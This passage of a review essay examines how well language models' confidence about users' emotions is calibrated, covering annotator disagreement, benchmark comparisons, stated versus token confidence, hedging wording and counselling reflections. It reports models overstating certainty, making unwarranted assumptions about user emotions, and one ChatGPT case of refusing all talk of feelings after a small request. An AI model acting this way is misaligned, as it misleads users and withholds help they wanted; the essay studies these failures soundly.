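ECE requires a correct answer for each text, which emotion datasets usually take from a majority vote. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is a problem. If 60 of 100 readers call the writer of a message sad and 40 call them envious, a model that assigns 60% to sadness and 40% to envy matches the readers exactly. Over a thousand such messages, the majority label and the model's top answer are always "sad", so the model is right every time at 60% confidence and its ECE is 0.40. To bring its ECE to zero, the model would have to be certain of sadness, which would be appropriate only if the task were to predict the majority label.

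Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its makers had chosen pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on. An "oracle" whose probabilities exactly matched the share of people choosing each answer had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on the task, had a better ECE, 0.14, even though it picked the majority answer only 74% of the time.

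Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. This distance is the fraction of votes that would have to move for the two to match. A researcher who checked only ECE would have missed the remaining gap.

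Although ChaosNLI is about logic, the argument applies wherever competent readers differ, including about feelings. It does not apply in the same way to author labels, because each message has one writer and ECE against that writer's report makes sense. The argument also doesn't show that the share of readers who see an emotion is the right confidence that the writer felt it. If 60% of readers see sadness in a certain kind of message, the proportion of writers who felt sad could be 30% or 90%.

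Comparing a model with a divided readership requires measures that work on whole label distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of readers who choose emotion k. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same emotion and 1 if readers split evenly between two emotions. The split described earlier, 40% "confused", 40% "disappointed" and 20% "neutral", has an entropy of about 1.5.

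Two distributions can have the same entropy and name entirely different emotions, so researchers also need a measure of how far apart they are. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL(p ‖ m) = Σₖ pₖ log₂ (pₖ / mₖ) measures how poorly m describes p. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no emotion in common. If readers split evenly between sadness and envy and a model answers "sadness" every time, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.31.

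### How models' labels compare with the spread of human labels

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It used 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each labelled by three to five people, and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a dataset in which people rate valence, arousal and dominance (how in control someone feels) from 1 to 5. Four models labelled every text 40 times, ten times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 640,000 responses. None of the four models had been trained on these datasets. The study compared them with a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

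The shares of a model's 40 responses that named each emotion gave a distribution to compare with the human one. In the GoEmotions results below, the entropy correlation measures whether the texts with the most varied human labels also have the most varied model labels. It is a rank correlation, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Isotonic regression is a correction applied afterwards.

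| Model | Divergence from people | Entropy correlation | Divergence after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 | – |

The entropy correlations are the results most relevant to uncertainty. At correlations of 0.20 to 0.24, the spread of an untuned model's answers explains roughly 5% of the variation in how the texts rank by the spread of people's answers. For the fine-tuned model, it explains about 22%. So if an untuned model gives the same answer 40 times, that is very little evidence that people would agree about the text.

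Some of the divergence comes from the study's design. Small panels hide some disagreement, so a model that correctly gave an even split would score 0.31 whenever three readers happened to agree. Models were also told to select every emotion that applied. If three people all chose "sadness" and the model always answered "sadness" and "disappointment", it would also score 0.31, though few people would call that a serious error. RoBERTa had learned these annotators' habits and may have seen some of the 2,000 comments in training. Even so, the gap is large. On comments where all the annotators agreed, RoBERTa's average divergence was 0.10, while the untuned models ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. Divergence rose for every model as people agreed less.

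Three of the untuned models found more negative emotion than people did. They chose "disapproval" more often than the annotators, by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for Llama. GPT and Llama also underused "neutral", by 12 and 14 points. A chatbot with this tendency would read a complaint into a remark that most people would consider neutral. But all three models also overused "amusement", by 9 to 15 points, and each exceeded the human rate on at least 21 of the 28 labels. Part of the excess negative emotion may therefore come from a tendency to name more emotions overall, which Li and colleagues also found when they compared models with writers.

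Qwen3-8B erred in the other direction, overusing "neutral" by 16 points. It had the lowest divergence of the untuned models, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this more to caution than to understanding. This fits the results on EmoBank, where Qwen's ratings had the smallest average error but the weakest correlations with people's ratings, because they stayed near the middle of the scale. Someone choosing a model by its average score could end up with the one that distinguishes least between users.

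The models did best on feelings that writers name outright. The correlation between a model's labels and people's ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and from 0.51 to 0.66 for love, but only from 0.06 to 0.18 for realization and from 0.06 to 0.13 for nervousness. Inoshita and colleagues scored how openly each emotion shows in words. The score combines how close the emotion's name is in meaning to the texts that express it with how often those texts contain a word associated with it. It correlated at 0.51 with how well models matched people on each emotion. The pattern was similar on EmoBank, where the models tracked valence (0.49 to 0.67) much better than arousal or dominance (0.19 to 0.34). A well-calibrated model would be far less sure of the emotion in "Good for her" than in "Thank you so much".

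Inoshita and colleagues also tried to correct the models' distributions after the fact, learning each correction on four fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest. Temperature scaling helped little. Subtracting each model's average excess for each emotion helped GPT and Llama, which had strong biases. Isotonic regression, which fits a separate rising curve for each emotion to map the model's rate to the human rate, did best. It cut divergence by 12.0% for GPT, 11.8% for Claude and 14.4% for Llama, but made Qwen slightly worse. Even for the three models it helped, more than a third of individual comments did not improve, and each model's divergence stayed far above RoBERTa's 0.30. Such a correction can reduce a model's overuse of "disapproval" but can't help it distinguish a joke from a similar comment that was meant seriously.

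Repeated sampling is only a proxy for a model's uncertainty. A language model chooses each word according to the probabilities of the possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always takes the top word, so ten answers will be nearly identical even if the second choice was almost as likely. At temperature 1 the answers vary more, so the same model appears less certain. Llama's divergence from people fell from 0.636 at temperature 0 to 0.568 at temperature 1, and Qwen's fell from 0.547 to 0.454, although the models themselves had not changed. People also disagree because they bring different experience to a text, whereas repeated samples from one model all reflect the same training. If that training taught the model to infer envy from every mention of a sister's success, all forty of forty samples will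 infer envy.

### Two measures of confidence in one model

Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is, or look at the probability it assigned to the words in its answer. Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) did both in *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*. Their dataset, EmoScene, has 4,731 short scenes written by GPT-4o, which was told to show emotions without naming them. In one, a woman named Sylvia sits in a café with damp palms, working out what she might say if she joined the group at the next table. Three English instructors decided whether each character felt each of eight emotions, and the majority answer counted as correct. The models answered the same yes-or-no questions after reasoning step by step.

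The models were far too confident when confidence was measured as the probability they gave the answer word. Their average confidence ranged from 0.92 to 0.998, while their accuracy was only 0.71 to 0.84. That accuracy is close to what a model would get by always answering "no", which would be right about 78% of the time because the average scene has only 1.77 of the eight emotions.

The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and some rated it far too low. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings averaged 0.47, against an accuracy of 0.84. Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 0.43, against an accuracy of 0.76. Mistral-Nemo's ratings were close to its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident on the same answers by the other measure.

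The contradiction is less surprising given that the two numbers measure different things. The word probability is measured after the model has reasoned. Once a model has written that Sylvia is clearly afraid, "yes" will almost certainly follow, and its probability reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Michael and colleagues had the same problem and warn that answers stated during reasoning bias the probabilities of the final answer.

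The 1-to-5 scale has a different flaw, which is that it rates the evidence for an emotion rather than the chance that the answer is right. Its instructions define 1 as a scene with "almost no clues about the emotion" and 5 as one where the emotion is explicit or completely clear. If nothing in the café scene suggests disgust, a model that follows the instructions should answer "no" with a confidence of 1, even though that answer is almost certainly correct. Most of the right answers in EmoScene are "no", so this could explain much of the apparent underconfidence.

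The inflated probabilities still contained some information about where the models were likely to be wrong. Kotaprolu and colleagues adjusted the models' answers using data on which emotions tend to occur together. For Qwen2.5-7B, this corrected about one extra answer per scene in the quarter of scenes where the model was least sure, and almost none in the quarter where it was most sure. A model can be overconfident throughout and still be less confident where it is more likely to be wrong, and a simple correction can't supply that pattern if it is missing. The study used open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

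Wang and colleagues tested some more capable models, which did no better. Their eight models rated texts on 14 qualities that social scientists measure, including politeness, formality and EmoBank's three scales. Each model gave a score from 0 to 100 and the probability that this score was within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points. GPT-5-mini ordered the texts most nearly as people did, with a correlation of 0.605, but its stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.466. The smaller GPT-5-nano ordered them less well but had a lower ECE of 0.342, so better judgement evidently does not by itself bring better calibration.

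How confidence was measured mattered as much as which model was used. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 0.459 for stated confidence and 0.180 for the probability of the score's own digits. It rose to 0.597 when the researchers asked the model whether its score was correct and used the probability of the word "true". Repeated sampling did badly for the larger models. On a smaller set of texts, it gave GPT-5-mini an ECE of 0.654, compared with 0.466 for stated confidence. This is another reason not to treat a model's consistency across samples as a sign that it is right. These figures are averages over all 14 qualities, so they do not show how well calibrated the models are on emotion alone.

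One explanation for such discrepancies is that a model's internal signal of how likely it is to be right is separate from the signal behind the confidence it states, a finding by Miao and Ungar that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes. The 2026 paper also reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were correct.

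### Confidence in other kinds of answer

Research on factual and logical questions is further along, because those questions have undisputed answers. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions, from science trivia to law school entrance problems. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the answers right.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked them to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables give the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. People show the same pattern. Part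 of it is statistical, because confidence that tracks accuracy only loosely falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones.

If this holds for feelings, models will be most overconfident about the messages that are hardest to read. The lifespan question is obviously harder when the target is one year wide instead of twenty, but nothing in a two-line message about a sister's job shows how hard it is to tell what the writer feels.

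Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score was 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8%. Reasoning may help because it brings up considerations against the first answer. It is unclear whether it would also improve calibration when models infer a user's feelings, because the right answer often depends on facts about the user that reasoning cannot recover.

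*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of three models, found that their confidence varied with difficulty even less than people's does. Asking for confidence separately, before the model had produced any answers, reduced the problem. On expert-written physics questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 43% to 21%. On easy questions, where there was little overconfidence to remove, the method often made calibration worse. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or a layperson, stated confidence rose for the expert and fell for the layperson while accuracy stayed about the same, so stated confidence partly reflects the role a model is playing. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that broad evaluations have found large prompt effects and no method of asking that works best everywhere.

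Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four options presented as the answer. The answer appeared in either the model's turn or the user's, and the model then judged how likely that answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Since only one option can be right, confidence across the four should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

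Much of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the same study, that training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13. Presenting an answer as the model's own adds to the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking a model to assess it, which improved calibration without retraining.

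A conversation about feelings puts the model in the less favourable position, because its earlier readings of the user's emotions stay in its own turns. A model that has already written "It's okay to be jealous" may then be more confident that the user is jealous than if the user had brought up jealousy. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers and leave open whether the same holds for subjective ones.

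There is some evidence that models also become more certain of their interpretations of people as a conversation continues. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight models 604 invented episodes in which someone's behaviour could mean several things. A scripted user asked for explanations, then returned to the question three more times without adding any facts, finally asking for a clearer answer. At first, the models gave under 5% of their explanations in highly certain terms. They sounded more certain by the end, and more certain than when the user asked the same final question straight away, so the request for clarity cannot fully explain the increase. The study does not measure calibration, because the episodes have no correct explanation and the researchers judged certainty from wording. But the models received no new evidence that would justify greater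 certainty.

### Confidence measured against the writer

No published study appears to have measured how well language models' confidence matches writers' own reports of their emotions. Li and colleagues had the writers' own labels but scored only the models' choices. The models' precision was 0.38, so a model that made similar readings with average confidence much above 40% would be overconfident.

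The error will usually be toward overconfidence. A model gets the same text whoever supplies the label, so its confidence stays the same when researchers switch from observer labels to author labels, and any fall in accuracy adds directly to overconfidence. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found such a fall across several datasets when models trained on observer labels had to predict what speakers reported about themselves. Models did better on material that seemed to matter personally to the speaker, which suggests that the gap and the added overconfidence will vary a good deal from one message to the next.

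*DepressLLM* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It trained a model on people's accounts of their lives and their scores on the PHQ-9, a self-report questionnaire about symptoms of depression. The model gives a confidence level with each classification. Psychiatrists reviewed cases in which the model was highly confident but contradicted the questionnaire, and they often found its classification closer to their own judgement than the questionnaire score was. They pointed to known weaknesses of self-report, such as people's limited awareness of their own emotions. Some apparent overconfidence against self-reports may therefore be error in the reports. But the psychiatrists judged from the same written accounts as the model, and clinicians have an independent standard for depression, whereas there is none for whether a user felt envious on a particular day.

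Data suitable for testing calibration on emotions now exist. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a competition in which teams predicted American service workers' ratings of their own valence and arousal. The workers wrote essays and lists of feeling words over several years and gave ratings with each one. A calibration study could use the same essays and also ask each model how likely its prediction was to fall within a point of the writer's rating.

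## How wording conveys confidence in a reading

Users rarely see a model's confidence as a number. After reading "My sister got the job I applied for. Good for her", a model might assign a 45% probability to disappointment, which could be well calibrated, but then write "You're disappointed". That statement hides the model's uncertainty from the user. Calibration helps users only if the wording conveys it, and some common wordings make claims about the user without looking like claims.

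### From assertion to silence

The replies below are ordered roughly from the most committed to the least.

| Wording | Example | What it commits the model to | How the user can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "You're hurt." | The user is hurt. | "No, I'm not." |
| Presupposition | "Being hurt like this is hard." | The user is hurt, though the sentence is about how hard that is. | By stopping to dispute something the model treated as settled. |
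| Reassurance | "You're not broken." | On its face, something almost always true. By implication, the user feared otherwise. | "I never thought I was." |
| Tentative statement | "You may be hurt." | Hurt is a serious possibility. | "Not really." |
| Alternatives | "Was that a disappointment, or a relief, or a bit of both?" | One of these probably fits. | By choosing one or naming another. |
| Open question | "How do you feel about it?" | The feeling is worth asking about. | By answering. |
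| Silence | "Are you applying anywhere else?" | Nothing about feelings, at least in words. | There is no claim to correct. |

An assertion is bold, but a user who disagrees can easily see what to reject. Offering alternatives lowers the risk of being wrong but says less. Of the 100 people imagined earlier who lost a job to their sister, "You're disappointed" is right for 45 and "You're disappointed or envious" for 70. But the 20 who are glad may take the longer list as a sign that gladness would be odd.

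Questions vary in how open they are. "How do you feel about it?" lets the user name almost any feeling, while "How are you coping?" implies there is something to cope with. "Are you jealous?" suggests one answer and makes the user consider jealousy even if they hadn't thought of it.

A model can imply a reading of the user's emotional state without stating it, for example by using a soothing tone or including a crisis line number. The user may notice that the response doesn't fit but have no explicit claim to dispute.

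### Claims that don't look like claims

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The usual test is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question and check what it still takes for granted. "Being hurt like this is hard", "Being hurt like this isn't hard" and "Is being hurt like this hard?" all presuppose that the user is hurt. A user who replies "No, it isn't" therefore concedes that they are hurt and disputes only that it is hard. To reject the presupposition, they would have to write something like "Hang on, who said I was hurt?" Because that takes more effort and can sound defensive, many people will let the presupposition pass.

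Sympathetic replies often presuppose an emotion. "Your jealousy makes sense" and "It's okay to be jealous" both comment on the jealousy as if it were established. Instructions can do the same. "Stop spiralling" presupposes that the user is spiralling, because people can only stop what they are already doing.

A hedge in a sentence about a user's emotion can apply to the wrong claim. In "Your hurt may take a while to fade", "may" expresses doubt about how long the hurt will last, but the sentence still assumes that the user is hurt. Someone counting hedging words would score this reply as cautious.

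Reassurance can imply a reading of the user's emotional state without stating it. People normally deny things only when somebody might believe them, so "You're not broken" suggests that the user feels broken, or gave that impression, even though the sentence is true of practically everyone. Similarly, if a colleague says after a talk, "That wasn't a disaster", the person who gave it will wonder who thought it was. The suggestion is also deniable, since the model wrote only that the user is *not* broken. If the user had written "I feel broken", the same words would simply be an answer.

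### How people take markers of certainty

The best figures on how much a "probably" or a "definitely" affects readers come from factual questions. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", without the answer. They chose between using the AI's answer and looking it up later, so they had little except the wording to base their choice on.

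Participants relied on responses that opened with strong certainty 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. People tend to rely even more on responses with plain openings like "The answer is", which express neither certainty nor doubt.

The researchers also had three models answer multiple-choice exam questions and include a marker of certainty with each answer. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English answers, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 38%. Multiplying these error rates by the 66% reliance rate gives a chance of about 7% for GPT-4o and 25% for Llama that a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and accepted. These estimates are rough because the reliance and error rates come from different sets of questions.

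"You're hurt" is a plain statement in this sense. If people treat plain statements about feelings as they treat plain answers about capitals, a model can overstate its confidence just by leaving out the hedge, without adding "clearly" or "definitely". The comparison is limited because few people know the capital of Kiribati, whereas most users know something about how they feel and can check the claim against it. Users who struggle to identify their own feelings are more like the people in the study, though they can't look up the answer.

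People also disagree about how much certainty a phrase expresses. Three annotators per language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. English annotators rated "It is likely" as moderate, while German annotators rated its nearest equivalent, "Es ist wahrscheinlich", as weak. A model that hedges equally often in two languages may therefore sound more confident in one of them.

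### When a hedge becomes a habit

Japanese speakers hedge routinely, and so did GPT-4o when it answered in Japanese. There, 59% of its markers were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Rathi and colleagues found that the same people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so frequent hedging may not protect Japanese users from relying on the model too much. If hedging is the normal way to talk, listeners learn little about a speaker's doubt from hearing a hedge. This is relevant to "it sounds like", a phrase that chatbots and counsellors both use often.

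A phrase like "it sounds like" conveys a model's confidence only if the model sometimes leaves it out. Suppose a model makes 100 readings, of which 50 have a 90% chance of being right and the other 50 a 40% chance. If it begins all of them with "it sounds like", the user can't tell the stronger readings from the weaker ones and can at best assume the average of 65%. If it uses the phrase only for the weaker 50, the user can assume about 40% for readings with the phrase and about 90% for those without it.

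Counsellors noticed long before chatbots that tentative phrases can sound formulaic. UNC School of Medicine (2025) warns in its training material that clients who hear "it sounds like" or "what I hear you say" too often start to notice "counselor speak" and may tune out. In an old joke about the psychologist Carl Rogers, which Counseling Today (2017) retells as apocryphal, a client says he is really depressed and Rogers replies, "Sounds like you're really depressed." The joke works because the client has just said so, which leaves Rogers nothing to be tentative about and makes the phrase plainly a formula.

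Even when "it sounds like" is so overused that it no longer indicates how likely a reading is to be right, it probably still softens the reading. Taken literally, the phrase describes how the message comes across, so the user can reply "Does it? I didn't mean it that way" without disputing a claim about their inner life. A user who is told "You're hurt" has to dispute that claim in order to disagree.

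### What counsellors mean by a reflection

Much of this language comes from counselling, where a reflection is a statement that tells the client what the counsellor has understood. Rogers did more than anyone to spread the practice but came to dislike the name. *Behind the Mirror* (Arnold, 2014) traces how his view changed. In 1942 Rogers wanted therapists to act as a mirror, using only what the client had already expressed and keeping their own insights to themselves. By 1975 he wrote that the word "reflection" made him cringe, because people had turned it into a mechanical trick of repeating the client's words.

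In a short 1986 paper, Rogers wrote that he was trying to find out whether he had understood, not to reflect feelings. Each response contained an unspoken question: "Is this the way it is in you?" (reproduced in the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy's *Culture of Empathy Builder*). He proposed calling these responses "testing understandings" or "checking perceptions". Arnold explains that such a response also invites correction, and that without this invitation it tends to do harm, coming across as wooden and authoritarian. Arnold therefore advises therapists to word reflections tentatively.

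Other counsellors seem to advise the opposite. CSH's *Motivational Interviewing and Effective Communication Techniques* (2013), a guide for staff in supportive housing, tells listeners to form a reasonable guess and voice it as a statement, on the grounds that questions distance people from their own experience. UNC School of Medicine suggests starting directly with "you", as in "you are really frustrated that you have to come to see me", which is an unhedged assertion when written down.

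The two kinds of advice are easier to reconcile in a consulting room than in a chat window. A counsellor can say "you're really frustrated" with a slight lift in the voice, then wait and watch the client's face. The tone and the pause show that the statement is a guess. In a chat window, the user sees only the words, often followed by four more paragraphs that build on the guess. A model that copies the wording of good counsellors therefore sounds more certain than they do.

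The counsellor also has a better chance than a chatbot of noticing a mistake. *OARS*, training material from the Minnesota Department of Human Services, encourages counsellors to reflect feelings that clients haven't stated, as in "Your children aren't living with you anymore; that seems painful for you." It explains that if the guess is wrong, the client corrects it and the conversation moves on. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which the correction nearly didn't come. A therapist offered a client, called Paula in the paper, an ambitious guess about where her feelings of failure came from. Paula was silent, sighed deeply, was silent for another 8.8 seconds, and only then said "no". A chatbot would have received only the "no", without the silences or the sigh, and would have received nothing if Paula had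 decided not to type it.

### Guessing more and guessing less

Motivational interviewing, a counselling style William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help people change habits such as heavy drinking, divides reflections by how much they add. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said, while a complex one guesses at something left unsaid, such as a feeling. If a client says that their doctor referred them but they aren't sure it's what they need, a simple reflection would be that the doctor sent them and they doubt it will help. A complex one would be "You're feeling somewhat confused and frustrated about being referred here."

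For the sister message, a simple reflection might be "So she got it, and you're wishing her well." A complex one might be "Part of you is happy for her, and part of you wanted that job." The simple version adds little that could be wrong, but it still involves interpretation. If "Good for her" was sarcastic, even a faithful paraphrase gets the meaning wrong. Miller explains in *How Do Reflection Skills Work?* that meaning can be lost when people put it into words, when the listener hears the words, and when the listener works out what they mean. Typing removes only the risk of mishearing.

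Miller and Rollnick also offer a rule of thumb that counsellors should understate a feeling if they want to hear more about it. In an example that UNC School of Medicine (2025) reproduces in a separate post, a client says that she doesn't like the way her mother comments on how she raises her children. If the counsellor answers "You're really furious with your mother", the client retreats, saying that she isn't that angry and that it's her mother after all. If the counsellor answers "You're a bit annoyed with your mother", the client says "I'll say!" and describes how her mother is always correcting her.

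The client has the same feelings in both versions but describes them differently. The example is invented, so it can't show how often real clients respond this way. If they do, an overstated reading, besides being wrong, may lead the user to play the feeling down and give the model a worse report of it.

Understating a feeling is different from hedging. "You're a bit jealous" lowers the strength of the jealousy but expresses no doubt that it is there, so it is just as wrong as "You're jealous" when the user is only pleased. "You may be furious" expresses doubt but still describes a strong feeling. A careful reply to a message that gives little evidence might need both, as in "Maybe that stung a little." Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to match the intensity of what a client expresses, and someone who has written that they can't stop crying will not feel understood by "You're a bit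 down". GPT-4o already tended to choose "angry" where writers had put "furious", so telling such a model to understate feelings could make it miss strong ones more often.

A reflection can also influence what a user says next. A user who has just read "Part of you wanted that job" will probably talk about wanting the job. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with people who had schizophrenia. They usually spoke in favour of taking their medication after the therapist asked about or reflected reasons to take it, and mainly spoke against it after the therapist reflected reasons not to. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* reports a similar pattern in conversations about drug and alcohol use. Some of this is just people staying on the subject. Motivational interviewing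 uses the effect deliberately to draw out a client's own reasons for change, but a model inferring what a user feels has to treat it as a source of error.

### Whether reflections help

Nearly every counselling course teaches reflection, but Elliott and colleagues found almost no link between therapists' use of it and better results. They combined 43 samples, totalling 2,710 clients, and looked at results such as a more productive next remark, a better session or an improvement by the end of treatment. The average correlation was about 0.02, and it was close to zero at all three stages. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. The researchers suggest this may be because a more speculative reflection gives the therapist more chances to get it wrong.

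Therapists' empathy, which earlier reviews had measured separately, did correlate with better outcomes (r = 0.28). That is moderate by the standards of psychotherapy research and corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Part of the link may run the other way, because clients who are improving may find their therapists more understanding. Still, the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that the phrases themselves improve outcomes. Nothing in this evidence suggests that a chatbot would help users more by beginning more sentences with "It sounds like you're feeling".

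The review covers whether and how often therapists used reflections, but the researchers found no quantitative studies of how well therapists delivered them. It counted well-judged and clumsy guesses the same, so it can't settle how a reading should be worded. Based on close study of transcripts, the researchers advise therapists to be more tentative the further a reflection goes from what the client has expressed. Nobody has shown in a trial that clients do better when therapists follow this advice.

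### ChatGPT and "you're not broken"

In March 2026 OpenAI revised the wording of its most-used model partly for this reason. The company wrote in its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It published both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco".

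GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling the user that they weren't broken and that it wasn't just them. The user's eight-word question gives no sign that they felt broken. They may have been lonely, irritated after a bad date, or curious about the city. The model then listed possible causes, including that the user was "attracting the same emotionally unavailable archetype", and added that none of these meant they were unlovable, another fear the user hadn't mentioned. It hedged somewhat by introducing the causes as "often" true, and ended by asking what kept happening on their dates.

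The newer model's reply opened with the remark that a lot of people struggle with dating in San Francisco, and that usually nothing is wrong with them. OpenAI presents this as going straight to the answer without the unnecessary reassurance, but the reply still contains reassurance. It is now about people in general instead of the user, and it returns at the end, where the reply describes the trouble as usually "Not a personal failure." This is an improvement, because a statement about other people can be true whatever this user feels, and the user can decide whether it applies to them.

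The newer reply then makes a more direct claim than any in the old opening. The claim is that, based on how the user talks about relationships, they tend to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth. The user hadn't mentioned what they want in their question. "Tend to" doesn't express doubt about the claim, because it only means that the user wants these things most of the time.

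The claim may have had better support than the question alone. The same reply mentions that the user is about to move to New York, which isn't in the question either, so the model was probably drawing on earlier conversations. If so, "based on how you talk about relationships" is useful because it lets the user see where the reading comes from and dispute it. It would be more useful with a specific remark the user had made. The list would suit almost anybody, since few people looking for love would say they don't want respect, so a user's agreement doesn't confirm that the list reflects anything particular to them.

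OpenAI picked the two sample replies to advertise an update, so they can't show how often either model made assumptions about a user's emotions. The company gave percentages for the fall in factual errors but no comparable figure for these assumptions.

Users had been complaining for some time that ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026), people on Reddit said this made them feel "infantilized", and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. They objected to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling", both of which presuppose a state the user may not be in. Hall, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'*, notes that the stock replies had become memes. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how many others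 found the same phrases comforting.

In *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user describes telling ChatGPT about doctors who blamed a physical problem on mental illness. The user says the model then wrote "you're not crazy" whenever something similar came up. They thought the phrase was well meant but found it insulting, because repeating it so often implied the opposite. When they asked ChatGPT to drop it, the model wrote that it would never speak to their mental state again. This hurt too, because they liked talking about their feelings and only wanted one sentence gone.

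Their account is only one person's, but its second half points to a mistake that developers could make as easily as the model did, which is to give up a subject in order to remove a bad wording. The model could have dropped "you're not crazy" without refusing to discuss feelings, for example by asking "How did that appointment leave you feeling?"

### When to say it plainly

Hedges can sound legalistic or distant to someone in distress, as in "You might possibly be feeling somewhat upset". Piling them up makes this worse, because each one draws attention to the speaker's caution and away from the user. One is normally enough. "I wonder if that stung" sounds more natural than "I could be wrong, but it seems possible that this may have been painful", and expresses about as much doubt.

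A reply can be warm without sounding certain about the user's feelings. The model could respond to the sister message with "That's an awkward one, going for the same job as your sister." This describes the situation, and a user who is glad, envious or relieved could agree with it. It shows that the model has taken in what happened without telling the user how they took it. The studies of reflections don't show whether people find such replies as warm as "You must be so hurt", but researchers could test this.

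A hedge is a mistake when the user has already stated the feeling, because the model is acknowledging it rather than inferring it. If a user writes "My dad died this morning and I'm devastated", the reply "It sounds like you may be feeling sad" both doubts and understates what they said. "I'm so sorry. Of course you're devastated" is right because it uses the user's own word and keeps its strength. Similarly, if a user corrects the model with "No, I really am pleased for her", the reply should be "Good, I'm glad". "It sounds like you're pleased for her" would suggest that the model still has doubts.

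A model should state a user's feelings without hedging only when the user has reported them. A daughter who says she is devastated hasn't said that she feels guilty about not visiting, or that she needs to rest. "You're devastated, and you're blaming yourself" states her report and the model's guess with equal confidence, so a reader can't tell which is which. The model could instead say, "Of course you're devastated. Is anyone with you?" The first sentence needs no hedge because she has already said it, and the second asks for a fact the model doesn't have. Whether the model should ask a question or offer a guess depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

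## What confident misreadings do to users

A user who is relieved and reads "You're disappointed" may just ignore it and carry on typing. The case for worrying about confident misreadings depends on four premises:

1. Users take in the model's reading of them, whether or not they notice it.
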